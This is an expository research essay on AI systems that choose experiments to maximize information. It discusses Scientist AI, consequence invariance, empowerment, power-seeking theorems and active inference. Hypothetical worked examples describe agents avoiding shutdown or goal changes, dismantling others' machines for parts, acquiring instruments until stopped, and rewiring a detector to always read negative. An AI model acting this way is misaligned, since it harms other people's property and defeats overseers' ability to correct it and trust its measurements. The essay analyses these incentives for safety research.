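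Wu and colleagues also varied the discount factor, γ, from 0 (no credit for later progress) to 1 (full credit). Between 0.5 and 0.7, the models switched from mostly matching the one-step rule to mostly matching the planner. The four-switch laboratory has a similar threshold. With two steps left, building scores 3γ and testing scores 1 + γ, so building scores higher once γ exceeds 0.5. Partial credit for later results can therefore be enough to create an incentive to prepare.

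Each episode in these experiments began with a new task, so nothing a model did could improve its position in the next episode. There was also no outer process that selected models by their later success. The results are evidence about training under those conditions, and they don't rule out the failures that Krueger and colleagues found in environments that persist across episodes.

### The Scientist AI proposal

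In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. It has a world model, which generates theories and assigns each a probability based on the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They argue that such a system can help design experiments without being an agent.

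The system can't score every possible experiment, so they propose training one neural network to estimate the information an experiment would yield and another, the experiment generator, to propose experiments. The first network learns from simulated results:

1. The current generator proposes a candidate experiment.
2. The system draws a relevant theory at random, according to the theories' current probabilities.
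3. It draws an outcome, on the assumption that the theory is correct and someone has run the experiment.
4. It compares the probability of that outcome under the theory with its probability averaged over all theories. The logarithm of their ratio becomes the number that the network learns to predict.

If the candidate experiment tests one of the eight batches by itself, a positive outcome gives 3 bits and a negative one gives 0.19 bits. The network learns the average, an expected information gain of 0.54 bits.

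The generator then trains on these estimates, learning to propose an experiment more often the more information it is expected to yield. Another instance of the Scientist AI acts as a guardrail and rejects dangerous or unethical proposals. People run or simulate the remaining experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the cycle.

This procedure scores each experiment separately, so the generator is close to a one-step selector, but it samples experiments instead of always choosing the best one. If it sampled in proportion to information, it would propose the combined build-and-read design 75% of the time and the basic test 25%. It would also have a 52% chance of choosing the 1.1-bit test that ends the campaign. Sampling therefore weakens the one-step selector's bias toward these experiments but doesn't remove it. The guardrail would have to detect the harm in a protocol that disables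 a technician's switch.

### Consequence invariance

LawZero, a research organization developing the Scientist AI, focuses more on training the part that makes predictions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. It requires the estimator's training to have consequence invariance, meaning that nothing in the training depends on which effects of a prediction anyone would prefer. The training signal must also be myopic, rewarding only an accurate answer to the current question given the data at hand. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and objectives that optimize expected future performance.

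Fornasiere and colleagues add that the system has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world. If two theories explain the data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity and averages across both possibilities" instead of looking for an experiment to separate them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally define consequence invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their definition uses a swap of possible futures that the prior treats alike, leaving the past unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after the swap, with the labels exchanged. A consequence-invariant training process treats a predictor and its swapped version alike.

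In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will move up, that forecast becomes the true chance. A predictor could therefore steer the number toward 10 while staying accurate, by forecasting 75% when it is below 10 and 25% when it is above. But up and down are symmetric in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at 5 must forecast 25% at −5, whereas steering toward 10 would require 75% at both. The definition does not rule out steering toward 0, because that strategy is its own mirror image.

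The 2026 paper also forbids choosing among versions of the predictor by how well they performed after deployment. Such a choice would be an outer selection process like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. People can record what happens after deployment, but they can use the records only as data for a later training run. The current run therefore gives no reward for influencing which data people collect next.

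Bengio and colleagues also prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that this product should be small, but nobody can calculate either quantity directly in practice. They also acknowledge that consequence invariance is hard to verify from a system's answers.

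Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven approaches to AI safety and found that the Scientist AI was one of the two with the fewest ways to fail. But they expect it to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained systems for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a reason not to use it. They also think agency might emerge in sufficiently capable systems even if nobody trains for it.

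### Who chooses the experiments

The 2025 proposal trains a network to seek information, while the LawZero overview describes a system with no drive to learn more. The two are compatible if the experiment generator is separate from the estimator. The estimator supplies probabilities and is not rewarded for gaining information. The generator uses those probabilities to propose experiments, the guardrail removes some, and people decide which of the rest to run.

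Fornasiere and colleagues go further and say that users have no way to give the system a drive to resolve uncertainty. Adding the 2025 experiment generator would give them one, so their claim can be true only of the system without the generator.

The safety argument for the predictor doesn't carry over to the experiment generator either. Bengio and colleagues (2026) forbid any training signal that rewards the predictor for the expected consequences of using its answers. An experiment generator can't meet this condition, because it is scored on the expected result of carrying out its proposals. Bengio and colleagues place any agency the system needs in separate code that people can audit, and they leave the safety of agents built this way to future work.

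In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They warn that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a reward function. This warning applies to long experimental protocols, which are action plans. They also warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. They propose excluding such tampering from the allowed experiments and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is modeling.

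Separating prediction from choice can work well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the model Ibis0 predicted the results of biology experiments, and a fixed rule used those predictions to choose the next experiment by expected information gain. Together they gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best policy based on a leading general-purpose model. When the researchers asked Ibis0 directly which experiment to run, without reasoning first, it did no better than the other simple policies. People can also read and change a separate rule, including how far ahead it plans.

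### Predictions that change the world

As in the earlier bankruptcy example, a forecast can come true because people act on it. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt, but publishing a forecast of 50% or more would raise that chance to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate. A predictor rewarded for accuracy could publish either one, and its choice would affect whether the company goes bankrupt.

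Fornasiere and colleagues propose to train the estimator only on questions of the form "what would be the probability of bankruptcy if you were to output q?" In the example, the answer is 10% if q is below 50% and 90% otherwise. Each question has one correct answer, so the estimator cannot choose between futures. They say getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) have the separate, audited code decide which forecast to publish. It looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication, and if there are several, it can choose the one least likely to cause harm. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that is least definite about the future.

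Sometimes no forecast stays correct once it is published. Suppose technicians will service an assay machine only if the published chance of failure is at least 50%. The true chance is 10% if they service it and 80% if they don't. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow the code to publish the forecast with approximately the smallest error. Here that forecast is just under 50%, so the technicians skip the service and the machine fails 80% of the time. A forecast of 50% would be less accurate but would get the machine serviced.

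The 2025 paper suggests asking instead what would happen if nobody saw the output. The answer is 10% for the company and 80% for the machine. This removes the forecast's influence from the question, but people who read the answer can still act on it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that a second instance of the system check whether releasing the answer would cause harm. They also warn against questions that contradict the data, because if the system assigns the imagined situation zero probability, the requested probability is undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective.

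## Is seeking information a form of seeking power?

Better instruments, more reagent and continued operation would help a system with almost any goal. A system that acquires them to maximize information over a whole campaign can therefore look just like one that seeks power. The two behave differently when learning the answer means giving up options, which a power-seeking system would avoid, and when nothing is left to learn, since a power-seeking system would still try to acquire resources.

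### Measuring control in bits

Researchers measure an agent's control over its future with a quantity called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, illustrate it with a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. An agent's n-step empowerment in state s is the largest possible mutual information between its next n actions and the state it then observes:

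𝔈ₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. If every action has a predictable outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Unreliable actions lower empowerment. A switch that always sets a lamp as intended gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite one time in four gives only 0.19 bits.

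In this version, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets the agent react to what it sees and measures its influence on the whole path. With five possible actions per step, that influence is at most 2.32 bits per step.

Expected information gain, like empowerment, is a form of mutual information, but it measures how much the selector's observations depend on the target, while empowerment measures how much they depend on the agent's own actions. Empowerment also counts only what the agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the agent does not have to carry out any actions to calculate how it could affect the world.

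### A junction with four doors

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with four doors, each leading to a dead-end room. In one move it can stay or go through a door, so it can reach five places. Its one-step empowerment over its own position is therefore log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a room it can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

One of the rooms contains a record that shows which of eight batches is contaminated. A robot that maximizes one-step empowerment stays at the junction, while one that maximizes information about the batch enters the room and gains 3 bits.

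The robot can get from any place to any other in two moves, so all five places have the same empowerment at that horizon. But if the door to the record room locks permanently behind the robot, that room has zero empowerment at every horizon. The information seeker still goes in, because the record contains all the information that counts toward its objective.

The two robots behave more alike when there are many unanswered questions in different places. Suppose each room holds the answer to a different one-bit question, and one room's door locks behind the robot. If the information seeker has enough moves, it visits that room last, because going in earlier would prevent it from getting the remaining answers.

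Now suppose none of the original doors lock, and the robot can spend two moves fetching a key that opens 12 more rooms off the same junction. The key raises one-step empowerment at the junction from 2.32 bits to 4.09. The key's value to the information seeker depends on what the new rooms contain and how much time is left.

| New rooms | Moves left | Gain in empowerment | Gain in information |
|---|---|---|---|
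| 12 unread records | 40 | 1.77 bits | 12 bits |
| 12 unread records | 10 | 1.77 bits | 0 bits |
| Empty | 40 | 1.77 bits | 0 bits |

Entering a room and returning takes two moves, so with 10 moves left the robot can read four records whether or not it fetches the key. Fetching the key becomes worthwhile at 11 moves. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) attributes resource acquisition to empowerment, not curiosity, but gives no derivation or experiment. In the first row of the table, an information objective alone makes the robot acquire the key.

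### Influence in both directions

Abel and colleagues define a counterpart to empowerment called plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They treat the agent and its environment as two systems that exchange signals, and prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

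They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period can't add up to more than a fixed limit, so an agent that reaches the limit on one has none of the other. The limit depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations.

In one example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a hidden coin determines whether the light is on, and in the rightmost room, the lever does. In between, the lever controls the light more often in rooms further to the right. The mouse receives the most new information at the left end and has the most control at the right end.

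The mouse may gain new information in this sense and still learn nothing about a target. If the mouse knows the coin is fair, it learns nothing about the coin's bias from the light. If the bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the first observation gives 0.28 bits about it.

An agent can also learn while having zero plasticity, as Abel and colleagues define it. For example, if each setting of four hidden switches is treated as a separate environment, every environment is deterministic, so the agent has zero plasticity in all of them, even though it gains 4 bits by reading the switches. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version of plasticity based on the agent's beliefs or memory would avoid this problem.

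The limit allows an agent to have a lot of control at one time and a lot of plasticity at another. A selector does something similar when it builds an instrument and then takes readings with it.

### Agents rewarded for control

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment in two kinds of agent. One kept a table of outcomes, and the other, called Dreamer, learned a neural-network model of its world. In both, rewarding information gain led to more thorough exploration than rewarding novelty.

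The same work also combined information gain with empowerment, by adding or multiplying them. The locking room shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the robot's reward for each move is the information it gains plus its empowerment afterwards. Entering the room scores 3 bits once and nothing after that, while staying at the junction scores 2.32 bits every time. The robot therefore waits until its last move to read the record. If there is no fixed last move and the robot gives enough weight to the future, it never reads the record. Multiplying is no better, because entering then scores 3 × 0 = 0.

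Empowerment is also hard to estimate. According to *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), some methods measure only the control an agent has under its current policy, which can be far below the maximum. An agent trained with such a method could undervalue a tool it hasn't learned to use. The paper's method instead estimates the maximum from recorded data and uses the estimate to guide exploration.

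*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that learning about causes and gaining control are closely related. It draws on the view that knowing one thing causes another means knowing what would happen if someone changed the first. A robot that learns which valve feeds which tank can fill whichever tank it chooses, but only if it has access to the valves. Some knowledge brings no control at all, as when astronomers predict an eclipse they can't prevent.

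### The power-seeking theorem

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) presented the instrumental convergence thesis, which argued that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and protecting their final goals from change. If a designer gave a selector a new target while three switches in the old one were still unread, the selector would lose 3 bits by its current objective, so it would have a reason to prevent the change.

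*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem of this kind. It considers an agent in a world with finitely many states, each with its own reward. It defines a state's power as how well the best policy for each reward function could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose only the final state matters, and each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent is stuck with one final state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can still choose between two final states has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has a power of 3/4.

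They prefer this measure to empowerment, which needs an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of possible futures. If the states can be relabeled so that the first action's futures include all of the second's, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favor the first action as favor the second. For example, if an agent can end up shut down or in one of three rooms, and all four rewards differ, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing their average reward would tend to avoid shutdown.

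Gaining power is not always the best choice, even in this setting. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the action leading to the less powerful state is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

### Rewards for beliefs

The theorem assigns rewards to states of the world, while information gain depends on the selector's beliefs. We can address this by treating each combination of beliefs and physical state as a single state, but shuffling the rewards among these combined states gives misleading results.

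Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off. The selector's belief about it can be in one of three states: unread, known to be on, or known to be off. An information objective gives a reward of 0 for "unread" and 1 for each of the other two states, so the selector reads the switch. Now suppose a shuffle of these rewards moves the zero to "known to be on". Reading the switch then earns 1/2 on average and leaving it unread earns 1, so the selector leaves it unread. The same happens if the zero moves to "known to be off". Leaving the switch unread therefore earns more under two of the three possible shuffles, although reading always earns more under the information objective itself.

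This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires one action's possible futures to include a copy of the other's, because neither action meets that condition here. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy, and they leave partly observable worlds to future work.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasizes that the theorem describes most reward functions under certain symmetries, not any particular agent. Information gain is one particular objective, so to find out whether a selector would seek power, we need the Bellman equation, in which a resource's value is the number of bits it adds.

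### Information as a means and as an end

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains why information helps with almost any goal. The paper defines an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore at least as likely to accept free information as to decline it.

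Survival also usually adds to the lotteries an agent can choose from, since a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got if destroyed. Tarsney makes a similar argument for resources such as money and energy, but more tentatively, because assuming that they help with every goal requires some idealization.

These arguments show that agents with other goals have a reason to seek information, but not that an agent whose only goal is information has a reason to seek power in general.

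An agent that wants information for another purpose needs only enough to make its decision. Suppose it has to ship one clean batch out of eight, exactly one of which is contaminated. It can test a single batch with an error-free assay, ship that batch if the result is negative, and ship a different one if it is positive, so the batch it ships is always clean. The test yields 0.54 bits on average, and the agent doesn't need the remaining 2.46. An information maximizer keeps testing until it has all 3 bits but, unlike the first agent, has no use for a truck to deliver the batch.

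Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If only one outcome is bad, the agent prefers the first situation, where its chance of a good outcome is 1 instead of 5/6. If only one outcome is good, it prefers the second, where the chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. This problem doesn't arise for an information maximizer, because we know its goal and can rank its options by expected bits.

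### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems give little support to the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. An agent can have some reason to gain power without pursuing it to a catastrophic extent, Thorstad argues, just as a person can find money useful for many goals but refuse to rob a bank for it because they also value fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume little about how designers choose rewards and leave out agents with moral understanding.

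Thorstad objects to the way Turner and colleagues count states. Their argument about shutdown relies on representing it as a single state. Suppose we replace that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it, so we could make agents safe by offering it to them. If that would fail because agents treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to their behavior.

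The number of states doesn't matter to an information seeker. It would stay out of Dreamland if there were nothing to learn there, and enter if Dreamland held more of the answers than the world outside.

Thorstad's complaint about ignoring designers applies less to an information maximizer, because its designers did choose the objective. But having some reason to gain power still doesn't imply seeking it to a catastrophic extent. For example, a reason to calibrate an assay doesn't imply a reason to take over other laboratories.

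### How far would acquisition go?

Suppose a robot starts with one instrument, which reads one new bit per step. The robot can also use a step to double its number of instruments. The table gives the smallest number of instruments that lets it gain as much information as possible.

| Steps | Target of 100 bits | Target that never runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 256 |
| 20 | 8 | 262,144 |
| 100 | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

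If the target never runs out of information, the robot spends nearly the whole campaign acquiring instruments, until it runs short of materials or someone stops it. If the target has limited entropy, the robot acquires fewer instruments the more time it has. With a hundred steps, it can read everything with the instrument it already has, so even a small penalty for building would stop it from making more.

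A risk of termination, however, can give a selector a reason to acquire equipment quickly, even when its target is limited. If there is a 10% chance after each step that the campaign ends, a robot with a hundred steps and a 100-bit target gains only 10 bits on average with its single instrument. If it doubles its number of instruments five times first, it gains an average of 53.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. But a selector with four unread switches would gain no more from the power to bring about any outcome than from a test that reads all four.

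Whether a selector harms anyone by acquiring resources depends partly on which resources it needs. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends all defer to each other about pizza toppings, each has the power to decide the order. Data can be shared similarly, because a selector can copy a record and leave the original in place, but the reagents and instrument time it uses are no longer available to others.

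Thorstad also discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides its resources among regions of the world. They proved that an agent indifferent to what happens in a region will strip it of resources if this gains the agent more elsewhere. If the region matters to the agent by at most c, the agent will still strip it when the gain exceeds c.

The model doesn't apply exactly to information, because it adds up a separate score for each region, but similar reasoning does. Suppose someone else's machine stores the answer to one of the selector's one-bit questions, and the machine's parts could be used to build an instrument that answers three others. If the selector has no other way to answer those three, it gains by taking the machine apart, even if it can't read the stored answer first.

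Thorstad replies that designers can give a large weight to the region where people live. The formula for information gain has no such weight, so designers of a selector would have to add a penalty for taking what belongs to others.

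## What does active inference predict about agents that seek information and shape their surroundings?

An information maximizer values equipment, control and survival only for the information they help it gain, but an animal also has to stay warm and fed. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, tries to explain both curiosity and self-maintenance by the principle that an organism acts to keep its observations in line with a model of itself and its world. The theory's formula for choosing actions has one term for expected information gain and another for the observations the agent prefers, which helps separate the incentives that come from seeking information from those that come from having preferences.

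The theory defines the surprise of an observation o as −log P(o | m), which measures how poorly o fits the agent's model m. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the agent minimizes free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes or by acting to change what it observes. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat.

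### The dark room problem

If organisms minimize surprise, it is unclear why they don't find an empty dark room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable happens in it. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between its three authors. Friston answers that the puzzle comes from confusing how varied observations are with how surprising they are to a particular agent.

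Suppose an animal's model gives a 5% probability to darkness and divides the other 95% equally among eight daylight scenes. The observations in a dark room never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each one carries 4.32 bits of surprise. If the eight scenes occur equally often outdoors, the entropy there is higher, at 3 bits, but each scene carries less surprise, at 3.07 bits. The animal therefore leaves the room. A cave-dwelling animal whose model gives darkness a 95% probability would stay, because darkness carries only 0.07 bits of surprise for it.

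Thornton objects that this answer allows almost any behavior. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that each see a pink blob in the corner of their image. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, one does nothing, and one wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant and flees. All four minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. Friston replies that evolution selects among models, and that in any given environment one model has the lowest average surprise. Clark doubts that this explains every important feature of a mind.

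Sun and Firestone (2020) sharpen Thornton's objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. An agent in a dark room can accurately predict that it will get hungrier and then die, so minimizing prediction error doesn't by itself give it a reason to eat. They argue that it is either false or trivially true that people leave because they predict that they don't linger in dark rooms, since we could also explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still. They compare such explanations to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticized for using a notion of reinforcement too broad to explain anything.

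In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answer that organisms make optimistic predictions, some of them innate. An animal keeps predicting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, so it looks for food to make the prediction come true. They argue that the theory becomes testable once we specify the organism's body, environment and initial expectations.

Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what the agent wants, so this answer brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. They also point out that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to intervene, but the theory seems to imply that this person would drink more to make the prediction come true.

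Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that leaving the room raises prediction error now but lowers it later, because the agent learns about the world. Sun and Firestone object that this answer doesn't specify how far ahead the agent looks. It also has trouble explaining why a terminally ill person, with little time left to benefit from better predictions, would take a long-awaited trip.

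This dispute is mostly about whether the theory explains human minds. The charge of triviality is weaker for an artificial agent, because a designer can write down the agent's preferences before it acts. But a preference for daylight explains only why an agent leaves a dark room, not why it explores once outside. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) treats these as separate questions. The theory uses a different quantity to answer the second.

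### Expected free energy

To choose a plan π, an active inference agent minimizes its expected free energy:

G(π) = −(epistemic value + pragmatic value)

epistemic value = E[ D( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ]

pragmatic value = E[ log P(o) ]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, Q is the agent's beliefs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. P(o) represents the agent's preferences as probabilities, so an observation with twice the probability of another is worth one more bit. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) split the quantity this way in *Active inference and epistemic value*.

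Epistemic value is the expected information gain about s, measured as the average divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. If the agent likes all observations equally, log P(o) is constant, so minimizing G means maximizing expected information gain, as Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) show in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) also equates this special case with Bayesian experimental design, which goes back to Lindley.

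Even without preferences, an active inference agent may differ from a campaign-level selector. It tries to learn the state of the world at each future time. That state can change during the campaign, and the agent may be able to change it. In many versions of the theory, the agent also evaluates each future step separately, so it can count the same information twice when it plans.

### A mouse, a cue and some cheese

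The standard example from Friston, Rigoli and colleagues is a mouse at the center of a T-shaped maze. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse can move twice, but it can't leave the left or right arm once it enters.

In Sajid and colleagues' version, the correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time. The mouse's log preferences are 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for failing to find it, and 0 for everything else. These are natural logarithms, so the scores below are in nats. The one bit of uncertainty about the cheese is 0.69 nats. We assume that the wrong arm gives a reward 2% of the time and that the second move can depend on the cue.

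| Plan | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the center | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess an arm and stay there | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Visit the cue and stay there | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Visit the cue, then the arm it indicates | 0.69 | 5.76 | 6.45 |

Guessing has a pragmatic value of zero because the mouse is as likely to be wrong as right. After seeing the cue, it expects 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76.

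A mouse that could learn from earlier trials would skip the cue once it was slightly more than 75% sure where the cheese was, because going straight there gives it two steps with the cheese instead of one.

Sajid and colleagues simulated three agents for 50 trials each, with no learning carried over between trials. The active inference agent visited the cue and then the cheese every time. The agent that maximized only information also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the center. It had no use for the cheese once it knew where it was, just as a selector has no use for the contaminated batch once it has identified it.

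The third agent maximized only its preferences, and it was indifferent between visiting the cue and waiting at the center, even though the table shows that the cue leads to the cheese. This happened because the simulated agents chose among fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left". Before the mouse has seen the cue, such a sequence leads to the cheese only half the time, so its pragmatic value is zero. The active inference agent therefore went to the cue for its epistemic value. A planner whose second move can depend on the cue would visit it for the cheese alone, so it doesn't need an information term.

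### Where the information term comes from

Advocates of active inference often say that curiosity follows from minimizing free energy over the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, although all three also helped write the reply to Sun and Firestone that relies on expected free energy.

"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" argues that the natural way to extend free energy into the future gives a quantity different from expected free energy, called the free energy of the future. Information gain appears in it with the opposite sign, so an agent minimizing it picks the less informative of two actions that are otherwise equally good. The agent would not read a switch unless the reading helped it get something it preferred, which brings back the dark room problem. On this account, expected free energy rewards information because researchers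 defined it that way, and minimizing free energy doesn't require that definition.

Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the difference between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. It contains the same information term but also rewards observations that stay unpredictable even when the hidden state is known. If the agent prefers all observations equally, these two parts add up to the entropy of the observations, so the agent seeks entropy and is attracted to noise.

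Millidge and colleagues don't object to using expected free energy in practice. The dispute over its origin matters little to a designer who wants information about a particular target, because the designer can write expected information gain directly into the objective. The choice of formula matters more, because these objectives look similar but lead to opposite behavior.

### Making the surroundings fit the model

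Niche construction is when organisms alter their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. In active inference, it is another way for an agent to make its observations match its model, by changing the world instead of its beliefs. In the conversation with Friston and Thornton, Clark notes that human minds also develop in environments that earlier generations designed.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), a study of niche construction, explains that an agent without preferences fits its environment well when it knows what is causing its observations. An agent with preferences must also bring about the observations it prefers.

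A thermostat example shows how this affects what an agent does to its surroundings. Suppose a laboratory's temperature is equally likely to take any of eight values each morning, and the agent reads it exactly. The agent can install a thermostat that holds the temperature at 20°C. The agent's expected free energy per morning is the average of −log₂ P(o) minus the information gained from the reading, and lower values are better.

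| Preference for 20°C over each other temperature | Temperature varies | Thermostat holds 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 times as probable | 0.12 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 93 times as probable | 2.83 bits | 0.10 bits |

The agent with a strong preference installs the thermostat, even though it gives up 3 bits of information every morning. The agent with a weak preference leaves the temperature alone, because the natural variation is already close to the mixture it prefers. Active inference therefore doesn't imply that an agent always makes its surroundings more predictable.

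The agent with no preference seeks only to maximize its information about each morning's temperature. If someone else has installed a thermostat, the agent has a reason to remove it, because the thermostat makes the readings predictable and the agent would learn nothing from them.

If the agent is instead trying to identify which of eight batches is contaminated, the thermostat may also be useful to it, because a steady temperature could make the assay more accurate, as calibration did. An information maximizer has a reason to make its instruments predictable, but it gains nothing from a thermostat that doesn't affect the assay.

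### When the selector prefers certain results

Preferences about observations can also distort a search for information. Suppose a designer gives the batch selector a preference for negative results, perhaps because contamination is unwelcome. The selector can test one batch, test four pooled together, or rewire the detector so that it always reads negative. For each option, the table shows the sum of the information from the next reading and the preference value, assuming the assay makes no errors.

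| Value of a negative result | Test one batch | Pool four batches | Rewire the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 bits | 2.29 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 bits | 5.79 | 4 | 6 |

With no preference for a negative result, the selector runs the most informative test. With a moderate preference, it tests a single batch, because the result is negative seven times out of eight. With a strong preference, it tampers with the detector. The incentive to tamper comes from the preference, not the information term, as it did for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent with its delusion box.

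A designer could avoid this by defining the preference over the batches' actual condition instead of the detector's reading. The selector would then have no reason to rewire the detector, but it would have a reason to clean the contaminated batch if it could.

### Choosing experiments with people

Researchers already use active inference to choose real experiments. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) built a system that selects the next question or treatment in online studies. For each option, the system adds the expected information gain to the value of any preferred outcomes, then picks the option with the highest total. When the participant responds, it updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation.

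They tested the system in two experiments, using simulations and 200 human participants. In the first, it measured each person's ability by choosing questions based on their earlier answers, since it makes little sense to ask someone to memorize a long sequence after they have failed a short one. This reduced the number of questions needed by 30–40%. In the second, it searched for the treatment with the best outcome and identified it up to three times as accurately as a fixed design did.

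The system looks only one step ahead, because planning whole sequences would take too much computation during a live experiment. If it pursued only good outcomes at each step, it could settle on a treatment too early and miss a better one. The information term leads it to try treatments it knows less about, much as epistemic value led the simulated mouse to the cue. Gautheron and colleagues acknowledge that explicit planning would generally do better.

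The objective can also include penalties for practical drawbacks, such as questions that take people too long to answer. In the first experiment, the system could choose only from a fixed set of questions, so it couldn't build new equipment or change how the study recorded answers. The savings show that choosing questions for their expected information can work well with real participants, but they don't test whether a selector with more options would prepare or tamper with its experiments.

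## What has been seen in AI systems that choose experiments?

Automated laboratories mostly choose experiments one step at a time, usually to find a better product, such as a stronger alloy, rather than to gain information. Research agents built on language models can plan many steps ahead, usually toward a result that people have specified. Both kinds of system prepare and explore, but neither directly shows how a system would behave if its objective were to maximize information over a whole campaign.

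### What automated laboratories maximize

A self-driving laboratory combines robotic equipment with an algorithm that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the most widely used algorithm is Bayesian optimization, which searches for the conditions that maximize a measured quantity, such as the yield of a reaction. It fits a model to the results so far, uses the model to predict the result of each untested set of conditions and how uncertain that prediction is, and ranks the untested sets with a scoring rule.

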